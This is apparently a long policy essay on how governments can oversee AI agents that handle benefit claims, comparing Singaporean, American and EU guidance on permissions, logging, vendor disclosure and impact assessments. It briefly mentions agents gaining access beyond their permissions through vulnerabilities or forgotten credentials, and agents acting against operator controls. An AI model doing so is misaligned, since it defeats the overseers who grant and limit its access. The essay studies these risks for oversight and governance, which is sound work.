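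They distinguish two ways of bringing a person in. A checkpoint stops the agent at the same step in every case. With an escalation, the agent stops only when, for instance, the inputs conflict or its confidence is low. Escalation takes less staff time, but it is least useful for the claimant whose letter the agent has confidently misread, since nothing prompts the agent to stop. (A checkpoint would at least put her case in front of someone, though whether that person would notice the mistake is another matter.)

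An IMDA case study describes a simple way of choosing the level, used by the automation company Dayos. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer has to approve the fix. It doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. By the same scoring, suspending a payment would probably belong in that last group. The agency would still save a lot of labour, because its agent could still read letters, query databases and draft decisions.

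**A named official** has to set these limits and answer for them. M-25-21 already requires an official to sign the impact assessment and accept the risk, but that signature covers the use case. IMDA would tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This is weaker than it sounds, because if an agent is tied to a department, no individual may have to answer for it. Surace, a commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, wanted every agent to have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access.

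In the benefits office, the owner might be the head of claims. To control the agent rather than just take the blame for it, that person would need the power to withdraw its permission to suspend payments, and enough time to look at the alerts. The vendor couldn't take the role. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that governments can't shift public responsibility onto vendors or technical subcontractors, and should map who is responsible for what, from the developer to the audit office.

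### Official guidance and its legal force

Several governments have published guidance along these lines, and none of the documents described here is binding. Singapore's ministry for digital development announced the first version of the country's framework for agentic AI at Davos in January 2026 and presented it as guidance for organisations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework lists biased payment of grants among the harms an agent can cause, so it covers unfair treatment of people as well as hacking and data loss.

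The framework is also more specific than the American memo about when to review an agent again. OMB lets agencies set their own schedule, while IMDA advises organisations to define the events that trigger a review, such as a model update, a change to a tool or a drop in performance. A reworded prompt might need only a light check, but a new model or more autonomy may call for a full governance review. If a vendor replaces the claims agent's model in March, a review in December does little for the people whose claims the agent handled in between.

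CISA wrote its May guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, with cybersecurity agencies in the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). The guide is for both government and industry, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI*. The cybersecurity agencies recommend treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. They also recommend starting with lower-risk tasks, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*. A federal office that followed this advice would be unlikely to start by using agents for benefit suspensions.

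American standards for agents are at an earlier stage. On 5 February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST NCCoE, 2026). It consists largely of questions to industry, including how an organisation might identify its agents and which existing standards could be adapted. In an August NIST post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported that the paper had drawn over 600 formal responses. NIST published a second post in October, on design principles for managing agents' identities. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December.

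The most concrete American document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is now the administration's name for AI.) It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. If the claims agent found a way to suspend payments without permission, an agency following the practices would keep the evidence, shut down the activity and check that the limits held before restarting the agent. It would also notify the affected parties, a step OMB no longer requires after an ordinary adverse decision.

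NIST's work may still matter even without legal force. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that NIST frameworks often influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect. An agency's contracts could require each agent to have a separate identity, and OMB could add that requirement to the minimum practices. At present, an agency could apparently satisfy all seven practices while its agent used a caseworker's login, although the agency's own security rules might forbid that.

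### Permitted acts that are still wrong

Suppose the benefits agency adopts every one of these controls, and the head of claims decides that the agent may suspend up to 20 payments a day. The agent works under its own identity and opens only permitted files. It finds the woman with two employers, treats an ordinary overlap between jobs as fraud and stops her payment. This is the twelfth suspension of the day, so it is within the limit. The log is complete, the head of claims is accountable and no alert goes off, but the woman still can't pay her rent.

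Access controls determine which actions an agent can take, but they don't check whether those actions are lawful or fair. Whether it was lawful to suspend a claimant's benefits depends on benefits law and the facts of her claim, and whether the agent is fair depends on how it treats her compared with other people.

A milder example comes from a test in Singapore, where Google and three government bodies tried out an agent that operated a computer and browser to help people apply for social assistance. According to IMDA, in a significant number of cases the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. Narrower access to other systems wouldn't have solved this, because the agent already had the details and filling in the form was its job.

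Logging helped the testers see from the agent's recorded reasoning that it sometimes treated the extra details as relevant, or assumed it had to include everything it had been given. They could then write more specific instructions. But those instructions would go in the prompt, and IMDA prefers fixed software controls to prompts, especially for riskier actions. It is hard to see how a fixed control could replace the instructions, since someone has to judge which details are relevant to each application.

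Ranking systems by their permissions can also make some dangerous ones look safe. A fraud classifier has almost no permissions, yet governments wrote rules for such systems because officials act on their scores. An agent that can only draft suspensions might do the same damage if caseworkers sign whatever it drafts. Safin and Balta consider an agent with high autonomy and read-only access viable even under strict compliance requirements. This seems right for their example, an agent that summarises new legislation for an internal dashboard, but much less so for one that reads claimants' files and flags people for officials to investigate.

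Defenders can fairly reply that nobody is proposing to drop the impact assessment or the appeal. The existing rules are meant to establish whether a use is lawful and fair, and the new controls make those rules easier to apply to an agent. Testing is more informative when the agency knows exactly what the agent can do. With a limit of 20 suspensions a day, a bad model update can wrongly stop at most 20 payments before the next morning, instead of several hundred. The limit protects the people whose payments would have been stopped next, even though it applies to correct and mistaken suspensions alike.

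They can also build some legal requirements into the system's permissions. The payment system could block any suspension unless the agency had sent a letter, 14 days had passed and the file contained no unread reply. IMDA recommends building required procedures into the workflow because this is more reliable than instructing the agent to follow them. This check in the payment system would catch the case where the claimant's pay slips arrived but the agent never opened them, though it couldn't determine whether having two employers in one month amounted to fraud.

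An agency could write a rule for that too, but with each added rule the system would look less like a general-purpose agent and more like an ordinary program. A rule that every official can understand may also be unfair or even unlawful. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months, which may discriminate against women who took maternity leave.

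Least privilege is also hard to apply to general-purpose agents, because it assumes that someone knows the task in advance. If caseworkers keep giving the claims agent new kinds of work, the agency must either grant it broad access at the start or keep asking people to approve new access. NIST warns that constant requests train people to click "allow" without reading. IMDA acknowledges that today's authorisation systems mostly use fixed scopes, while agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the context. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow rules over a single "all-powerful" one. This is probably sensible, but it amounts to advising against general-purpose agents for this kind of work.

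NIST cautions that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still gain more access than it was given by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential. An agency therefore shouldn't treat a list of permissions as proof of what its agent can do. This risk is a reason to monitor agents and clean up old credentials. It also makes least privilege more important, since a forgotten credential with narrow permissions does less harm.

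### Evidence from organisations that use the controls

Organisations can clearly build these controls, but it is much less certain that the controls reduce the number of people wronged, because the available accounts mostly describe the set-up and the savings. In IMDA's case study, Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year, but the study doesn't include how often its agent made mistakes. The account of Terminal 3's payroll agent doesn't include an error rate or the number of payments the hardware blocked.

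A test at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, came closer to checking whether a control worked. The consultancy Knovel logged in to the company's agent through seven user accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about data those accounts weren't authorised to access, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. An agency could use the same method to check whether its claims agent discloses one claimant's file while working on another's. This would test access well, but it wouldn't show whether either claimant got the right decision.

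Singapore's GovTech, which builds digital services for the government, has the most relevant experience of introducing agents in stages. It gave coding agents to its own staff in October 2025, initially for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it set up central logging and a list of approved connections, and it is now extending the agents to developers in other government bodies. GovTech found that approvals were tiring people out, so it let users run agents in sandboxes (sealed-off environments) where some commands don't need permission. But a benefits office can't test a decision about someone's income and then discard it, as a developer can with code.

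The evidence for government use in general is no stronger. Xavier recommends a similar mix for public bodies, with role-based access, logging, risk tiers that account for reversibility, and triggers that automatically tighten controls or suspend a system after certain incidents, but says this approach hasn't been tested empirically. A benefits agency could test it by giving two comparable offices the same agent and letting it suspend payments in one but only draft suspensions in the other. Independent reviewers would then check a random sample of claims from each office, not just appeals, because some people who wrongly lose their benefits never appeal.

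## The case for moving duties to developers and continuous supervision

A benefits agency can deny its AI agent permission to suspend payments, but it can't change how the underlying model reads a claimant's letter. Only the company that trained the model can do that, and it may replace the model during the contract. Some people conclude that the use case is the wrong thing to regulate, and would put more of the duty on AI developers, have regulators monitor agents continuously, or both.

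Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt make this case in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), using the EU AI Act. They agree that the Act covers most agents but think it fits them badly because it tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each organisation involved has a well-defined role.

A fraud score meets these assumptions reasonably well, but the claims agent meets none of them. It is hard to say where the agent ends, because it combines a rented model, a vendor's software and the databases and accounts the agency has connected. Its risks change when the vendor updates the model or a caseworker gives it a new kind of work. At least four organisations influence what it does: the model's developer, the vendor, the benefits agency and whoever runs the wage database.

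Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These are anecdotes from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but they show that one system behaved acceptably in one office and badly in another.

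### Rules attached to a product

Gardhouse and colleagues call the Act's approach "artifact-centric" because it attaches duties to a technical object, either a system or a model. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. A general-purpose model faces stricter duties if its capabilities are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and the Act uses the computing power used in training as a rough measure of capability.

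Neither test depends on an agent's permissions. Suppose the benefits office has an agent that only drafts decisions, then connects it to the payment system. The agent can now do far more harm, but it stays in the same category because its intended purpose and training haven't changed. Defenders of the Act could reply that providers of high-risk systems have a continuous duty to manage risk and should reassess it after a change like this, but a provider can do so only if it knows about the connection.

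As Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge, the Commission has answered part of the criticism by refusing to accept a disclaimer of high-risk uses as sufficient. Its draft guidelines do less about risks that appear after a system is classified.

Gardhouse and colleagues would have regulators look first at an agent's surroundings, meaning its tools, permissions and interfaces. Regulators could then apply existing law on those surroundings, such as contract law, tort law (the law of compensation for harm) and financial regulation. This approach is close to the view that agents need their own permissions and logs. The main difference is that Gardhouse and colleagues don't expect the organisation using the agent to manage the risk alone.

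### Many hands

Their second criticism is about what ethicists call the problem of many hands, in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that none of them sees or answers for all of it. If the agent mistakes an ordinary overlap between two jobs for fraud, the developer can say that the vendor wrote poor instructions. The vendor can blame the wage database for recording the end of the first job late, the agency can say that it has no way of inspecting the model, and all three could be right.

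The AI Act divides duties between model providers, system providers and deployers, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies supplying an agent's tools are often none of these. The Act mostly leaves their cooperation to contracts. Incident reporting has a similar weakness, since providers must report a serious incident only when they can establish a causal link to their system or model. With an agent, the cause may lie in how several organisations' components worked together.

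Giving all the duties to the developer wouldn't solve this. The developer knows the model best but can't anticipate every risk that arises once somebody else connects it to particular tools. The benefits office knows those tools and the law, but not the model. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore think that some protections, such as preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, belong with the developer, while other risks need attention throughout deployment.

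Under this year's EU amendments, when a deployer takes on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. However, Gardhouse and colleagues note an exception for providers that have "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A benefits office that ignored such an instruction would take on all the provider's duties without any right to the original provider's help.

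### What an agency can learn from its vendor

American agencies get their information through procurement, which two OMB memos govern. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. The second memo, M-26-04, covers large language models and dates from December 2025. OMB wrote it to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, so its disclosure rules were not designed for benefit decisions. An agency can still use the disclosed documents to compare bids more broadly if it says so in the solicitation.

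| What the benefits office needs | What the memos provide | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer trained the model, and its known risks | A model, system or data card | The agency must request one; OMB sets no level of detail |
| Which uses the developer considers inappropriate | The acceptable use policy | The agency must request it |
| Information for the impact assessment | A sufficient description from the vendor | The agency should require it for high-impact uses |
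| The agent's performance on real claims | Time and access to test it on the agency's own data | The contract must provide for regular evaluation |
| How the vendor tests the system | A description of its procedures | The contract must include it |
| Changes a reseller made to the model's behaviour | Disclosure of added filters, instructions or training | Optional |
| Warning of new AI features | Notice before the vendor adds them | The agency should consider asking |
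| Protection from a worse version | A performance standard for new versions, or a return to the old one | Encouraged |
| The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Nothing, normally | Agencies should avoid demanding them where practicable |

The right to test is the best of these. The agency must use data it has chosen itself, as similar as possible to what the agent will handle in use, and should keep the data from the vendor so that the vendor can't tune the agent to the test. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but it must monitor them closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. A benefits office with a few thousand old claims could learn a lot about an agent this way without seeing its training data.

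Model updates are the weak point in periodic testing. OMB suggests evaluating a system quarterly or twice a year. If the vendor changes the model the day after a quarterly test, the agent could handle about 90,000 claims before the next one. An agency can use its contract to require advance notice of updates and a return to the old version, but OMB doesn't make it do either.

Many agencies also buy models through resellers or as part of a larger product. OMB accepts that what these agencies can find out depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate with the reseller. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

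Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the cards are only as useful as the details in them. She cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the training data only as coming from public, licensed and user-provided sources, among others. She also criticises OMB for relying on vendors' own evaluations and for asking agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable, when most of the big model companies already had contracts. Her criticism of self-evaluation is a little too strong, because M-26-04 supplements M-25-22 and the right to test still applies. But the government has said that its shared platform for these models, USAi.gov, has no guardrails beyond the providers' own, which suggests that agencies rely heavily on vendors.

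### Watching agents while they work

Gardhouse and colleagues' third argument is for what they call institutional monitoring. European regulators get most of their information before a model or system goes on the market. Providers must update it, but generally can do so through periodic reports. A report that is accurate when filed can miss what the agent later does with a new tool. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer regulators to monitor continuously how agents behave in practice, and suggest that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, pool information from different companies.

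They leave the design open. For the claims agent, a supervisor might receive weekly counts of suspensions and of those officials later reversed, along with a notice whenever the model or its permissions changed. If reversals doubled in the week after an update, the supervisor could ask the agency to go back to the old version. It could also ask the developer whether other customers had seen the same thing, which no single benefits office could do.

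The main obstacle is probably a shortage of staff rather than of legal powers. European authorities can already demand documents, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, examine source code. But the AI Office had only about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which work on other subjects such as robotics. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, employs 30 people who work almost entirely on the dangers of frontier models acting as agents.

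Low pay makes hiring harder. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR. Leading AI companies pay even more. These staff would supervise models. Continuous supervision of benefits offices would also require people who understand benefits law. In the United States the job would presumably fall to OMB, which alone enforces the minimum practices and collects agencies' lists of AI uses once a year.

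### Regulating the company

Another proposal is to regulate the company that develops the AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of special rules for any company spending more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. They leave open what the rules should be. These could range from making companies disclose their riskiest activities and their findings about their models to having the government supervise them like nuclear power plants.

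They reject rules based on a model's characteristics because those characteristics go out of date. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The governor vetoed the bill that September, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics by spending longer on each question. o1-mini would almost certainly have been below the bill's threshold.

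Ball and Ramakrishnan see other problems with rules on uses. A dangerous tendency, such as deceiving people, may arise in training, and an ordinary user has little ability to detect or correct it. Use-based rules can also cover trivial things, and they cite a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, as an example. It defined a consequential decision so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. This seems a fair criticism of the Texas bill, but it applies less to OMB's memo, under which the test is whether an AI output was a principal basis for a decision, and an agent's small steps are grouped into one use case.

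Their comparison with banks is more relevant to agents. Governments can approve drugs one at a time because what a manufacturer does later doesn't usually make a drug it has already sold riskier. They supervise banks as institutions because mismanagement can make a bank's safe product risky overnight. An agent that runs on a developer's servers is more like the bank's product.

Under company-level rules, there is also no need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report regularly on dangerous capabilities or tendencies in any of their models, and between those reports whenever they make a major decision that could add serious risk. These duties would apply whether the company calls a release a new model or a minor update.

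A company might try to avoid the rules by spreading its spending across subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that the tactic would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers. They still think the largest companies would need special rules in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

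Gardhouse and colleagues only partly agree. They accept that focusing on the developer avoids some of the Act's classification problems, but worry that a size threshold would miss highly capable agents from smaller organisations. Suppose a company of 30 people builds the claims agent on a rented frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rules would cover the model's developer but not the company that wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the payment system. Gardhouse and colleagues think much of the agent's risk comes from those instructions and connections.

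They also disagree about which risks to consider. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on new dangers from the most advanced systems, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons. Gardhouse and colleagues include those but also examine poor performance, privacy and unfair decisions, which makes their work much more relevant to a benefits office.

### The duties developers already have

Some company-level duties already exist. The most detailed are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are mandatory, and a provider that follows the code can presume that it complies with them. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe the code, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks;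 and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or not deploy it. By the time a model goes on the market, the provider must give the AI Office a report on its evaluations and safeguards.

Three American states have enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The laws in California and New York apply to large developers. Unlike the code, they are binding in themselves, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Laws that mostly require a company to have a framework can do little about a weak one. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around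 its own safety commitments in the past two years.

The federal government also reviews frontier models, under a voluntary framework linked to an executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework was confidential when ARI (2026) published a letter in September asking President Trump to release it. ARI also says the administration regularly prevents companies from releasing models, without specifying its criteria. If so, the review is largely mandatory in practice. A benefits agency still can't use much from the review in an impact assessment unless it can see what the reviewers found.

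The newest scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone. This is fairly close to the middle of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range, but without a statute. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

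The companies have since agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, although Hickok lists both as vendors on the government's shared platform. Microsoft also makes the two Copilot products that the Department of Energy reclassified.

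### What the claimant would get

None of these schemes would do much to help the woman with two employers. The agent misread an ordinary overlap between her jobs, an error unrelated to weapons, hacking or loss of control. An auditor could confirm that all of the developer's safety controls work without ever looking at a benefit claim.

The EU code comes closest to covering her, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes significant effects on fundamental rights. But the risk must also be specific to a model's most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A wrongly stopped payment would probably fail the first condition, since much simpler systems can also misread a letter. The Act gives individuals no right to sue, but she could complain to a market surveillance authority, or sue under other EU law if her rights were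 violated.

Ball and Ramakrishnan can answer that they never meant company-level rules to do this job. They say they don't consider how to regulate narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims, and they accept that impact assessments might be reasonable when an insurer or bank uses AI to decide claims or loans. They also point out that consumer protection law can operate alongside the supervision of financial companies. On this view, the benefits office would keep its assessment and its appeals, and the developer would have separate duties. This is a good reply, but making it means giving up the idea that the use case is the wrong unit for decisions like hers. The claims agent also fits awkwardly into this division, because it does a narrow system's job with a frontier model.

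Another reply is that developer duties can prevent ordinary errors on a scale no agency could match. Suppose 50 benefits offices use agents built on the same model, each handling 1,000 claims a day, and an update causes one more wrongful suspension in every 200 claims. Each office would make five extra mistakes a day, which it might attribute to chance or a confusing new form. A supervisor with figures from all 50 offices would see 250 and be far more likely to notice the fault, and the developer could fix it for every office at once.

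This is probably the best argument for adding developer duties and continuous supervision to the existing rules. But it depends on developers or supervisors measuring wrongful suspensions, which their current duties don't require. Gardhouse and colleagues' monitoring could include these figures if governments found the staff to collect and act on them.

In the meantime, an agency could get part of the benefit through its contract by requiring the vendor to keep the old version running until the new one passes a test on the agency's own past claims, and to tell the agency about faults other customers have reported. Vought's memo already encourages performance standards for new versions. It is unclear whether vendors would agree to these terms. According to Hickok, xAI supplies its Grok model to the federal government for 42 cents per agency under an 18-month contract. An agency paying so little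 may find it hard to control when the vendor releases new versions, although a vendor charging so little presumably wants the government's business very much.

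## Whether an agent's uses can be known and assessed in advance

Even if developers take on more duties, the benefits agency still has to write an impact assessment before its agent handles real claims. The assessment has to describe one use case and set out how the AI might affect people. This is fairly easy for a fraud score, but critics of the existing rules doubt it can be done for a system that picks its own steps. Defenders of the rules think the agency needs to know less in advance than the critics suppose.

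### What the assessment has to contain

OMB's M-25-21 requires seven items in every assessment. The benefits office could complete some of them for its agent as easily as for any other software.

| Item | What the office must provide | Can it do this for the claims agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit | What the AI is for and how it improves on the existing process | Benefit, yes; purpose, only while the agent keeps one assignment |
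| Data and model capability | A summary of the data used to design, train, test and run the AI, and its fitness for the purpose | Partly; the office knows its own claims but not the model's training data |
| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigation | Only in broad classes |
| Reassessment | A schedule, and what happens after a significant modification | Schedule, yes; "significant" is hard to define |
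| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | Yes |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI | Yes, though the reviewer can't see inside the model either |
| Risk acceptance | A signature from the person accepting the risk | Yes |

An office that had worked out the costs, set a schedule, found a reviewer and obtained a signature would have a document that looked nearly finished, and OMB might not notice how little the rest contained. For deployed high-impact uses, OMB's inventory form has a multiple-choice question on whether the agency completed an assessment. It also has text boxes for the training data and the potential impacts, but an agency can fill in either with a sentence or two.

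An assessment can state a fraud-scoring model's purpose in one line ("determining continued eligibility"), and that line stays true because the model can't do anything else. An agent's purpose, however, depends on its latest instruction. Suppose that in the fourth month of use a supervisor asks the agent to draft replies to members of Congress about delayed claims, and then to list claimants who seem to have moved abroad. The letters are probably harmless, but the list is a new kind of fraud detection, and neither request would prompt anyone to write a new assessment.

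OMB requires monitoring that can detect changes to the context of use. For an agent, the agency would need someone to compare new instructions with the assessed purpose, or software to hold any instruction that doesn't match. OMB also tells agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for closely related uses with similar risks. So one approval might cover ten kinds of routine letter, but it shouldn't cover the list of people who may have moved abroad.

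The item on data was plainly written for other kinds of systems. If a company trained a fraud score on ten years of the agency's own claims, an assessor could check whether those claims included enough people who had changed jobs. But a developer trains a general-purpose model on enormous amounts of text for no single purpose, and may describe that text in one sentence. The office can partly make up for this by measuring how well the model handles old claims. OMB seems to allow this, since it added "model capability" to the item in 2025.

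### Listing paths or listing effects

The potential impacts are the hardest part. Suppose the agent has twelve tools and makes ten calls in a row, choosing any of the twelve each time. The number of possible sequences is

$$12^{10} = 61{,}917{,}364{,}224,$$

or about 62 billion. At 1,000 claims a day, the agency would need roughly 170,000 years to see each sequence once, and the claims agent takes about 40 actions on a claim, not ten. The figure also ignores what is in each call, so a polite letter and a threatening one count as the same step.

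This is a good argument against listing every path, but it doesn't show that an agent can't be assessed. Most of the sequences are pointless, such as querying the wage database ten times. A fraud score that reads ten fields, each with twelve possible values, has exactly the same number of possible inputs, and nobody concludes that it can't be assessed. Its assessors don't need to list the inputs, because every input leads to a score and they know what officials do with scores. An agent's paths can affect the claimant in quite different ways, such as a confusing letter, a misfiled pay slip or a stopped payment, so an assessor needs to list those effects.

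A defender of the existing rules can reply that the assessment should cover classes of action and the worst effect of each. The twelve tools might fall into five classes: reading records, writing to claimants, editing the file, drafting decisions and suspending payments. For each class, the office would record the worst plausible effect on a claimant, how long it might take someone to notice, and how to correct it. The worst effect of editing the file might be that a pay slip disappears from view and the deciding official never learns it arrived. All 62 billion sequences are made up of actions from these five classes, so in a sense the list covers them. If the agent has no permission to suspend payments, the list has only four classes.

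But actions can do more harm together than any does alone. A letter sent to an old address is a nuisance, and suspending a payment when a claimant hasn't replied for 14 days may be lawful. If the agent does both, the woman with two employers loses her rent money because of a letter she never saw. An assessor who went through the five classes one by one might miss this. But five classes make 25 ordered pairs and 125 ordered triples, which an assessor could check in a week of tedious work.

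A list of an agent's worst possible effects is also not enough to tell a good agent from a bad one, since both can wrongly stop a payment. The official who signs needs to know how often the agent does this and to whom, which requires testing the agent and monitoring it in use.

The list of tools does have one practical advantage. It goes out of date when the agency connects a new tool, such as one for reading tax records, and someone in the IT department has to set up that connection. A new instruction leaves no trace outside the agent's own records. An assessment organised around tools would therefore probably stay accurate longer than one organised around a purpose, and M-25-21 does not stop an agency from writing one that covers both. The office can write a useful assessment for its agent, but it will be closer to an upper limit on the harm than a forecast of what the agent will do.

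### When an official's review is enough

The agency has to write an assessment only if its use of the agent is high-impact, which depends on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. An agent that suspends payments by itself clearly meets this test. The answer is less clear when the agent prepares the case and an official signs the decision.

The most detailed federal guidance on this is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent to agencies on 27 August 2026. It applies OMB's definition to common hiring tasks. OPM consulted OMB in developing these views, but they aren't OMB rulings, and M-25-21 prevails if the memo conflicts with it. The reasoning should also apply to benefits, since the definition is the same.

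Kupor calls the inquiry into whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision "functional, not formal". An agency has to identify what actually justifies the decision in its documented workflow, so a human signature doesn't settle the question. The European Commission also holds that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification. But if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the output is generally not a principal basis, because the official's own review justifies the decision.

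On this reading, OPM considers four uses of AI generally not high-impact:

- drafting job announcements, interview questions and similar material;
- supporting the evaluation of individual applicants, including résumé screening;
- checking a case file for missing documents before a final job offer;
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate.

Even scoring and ranking applicants can fall outside the category if an official can trace every score to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.

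The agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without independently reviewing the underlying record, or if their written reasons for an adverse decision merely restate the AI's reasons without checking them against the application. Using the aggregate analysis later to make a decision about an identifiable person counts as a separate use and needs its own assessment. OPM's model paperwork also commits the agency to reassess the use when the tool, criteria, workflow or context changes, or when an audit finds that the review isn't working as documented.

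OPM wrote the memo to get agencies to use more AI. Hiring took 87 days on average, against a target of 80. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. He gave the example of AI that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé. This use supports the hiring decision without becoming the basis for it, provided the official considers the whole application package.

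Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because its instructions were clear. But Anex-Ries objected that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without an agency classifying it as high-impact. One example was the evaluation of job applicants, where AI summaries and recommendations will influence who gets hired.

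Under OPM's own test, the use is high-impact if the summaries in practice determine the decision. But an agency classifies the use before it starts using the AI, based on how officials are supposed to work. An official who reads every document in the first week may be skimming them by the third month. By then the agency has exempted itself from the monitoring that M-25-21 would have required, and it would have to find the problem through the sampling and quality checks that OPM recommends.

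Legitimately qualifying for the exemption also takes a lot of staff time. If an official needed 15 minutes to review a benefit claim independently, 1,000 claims a day would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour days. Five officials signing decisions would have less than two and a half minutes per claim. An auditor could learn a good deal from the staffing figures alone. Will reports a complaint that government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that officials independently review everything.

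### When the agent has assembled the file

Suppose the benefits agency does all this properly. Its agent can't suspend payments, and an official with plenty of time reads every page before signing.

In the earlier example of the woman with two employers, the agent doesn't look for a notice of the date she left her old job. When she answers its letter with her pay slips, it files them under the wrong heading, then writes a summary that lists two employers. The official reads the whole file, finds two employers and no pay slips, and signs the suspension.

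Each of the agent's outputs was a search, a letter or a summary, and none of them decided the claim by itself. The official reviewed the record and reached an independent conclusion. But the agent had compiled that record without running one query, and the official couldn't see the omission.

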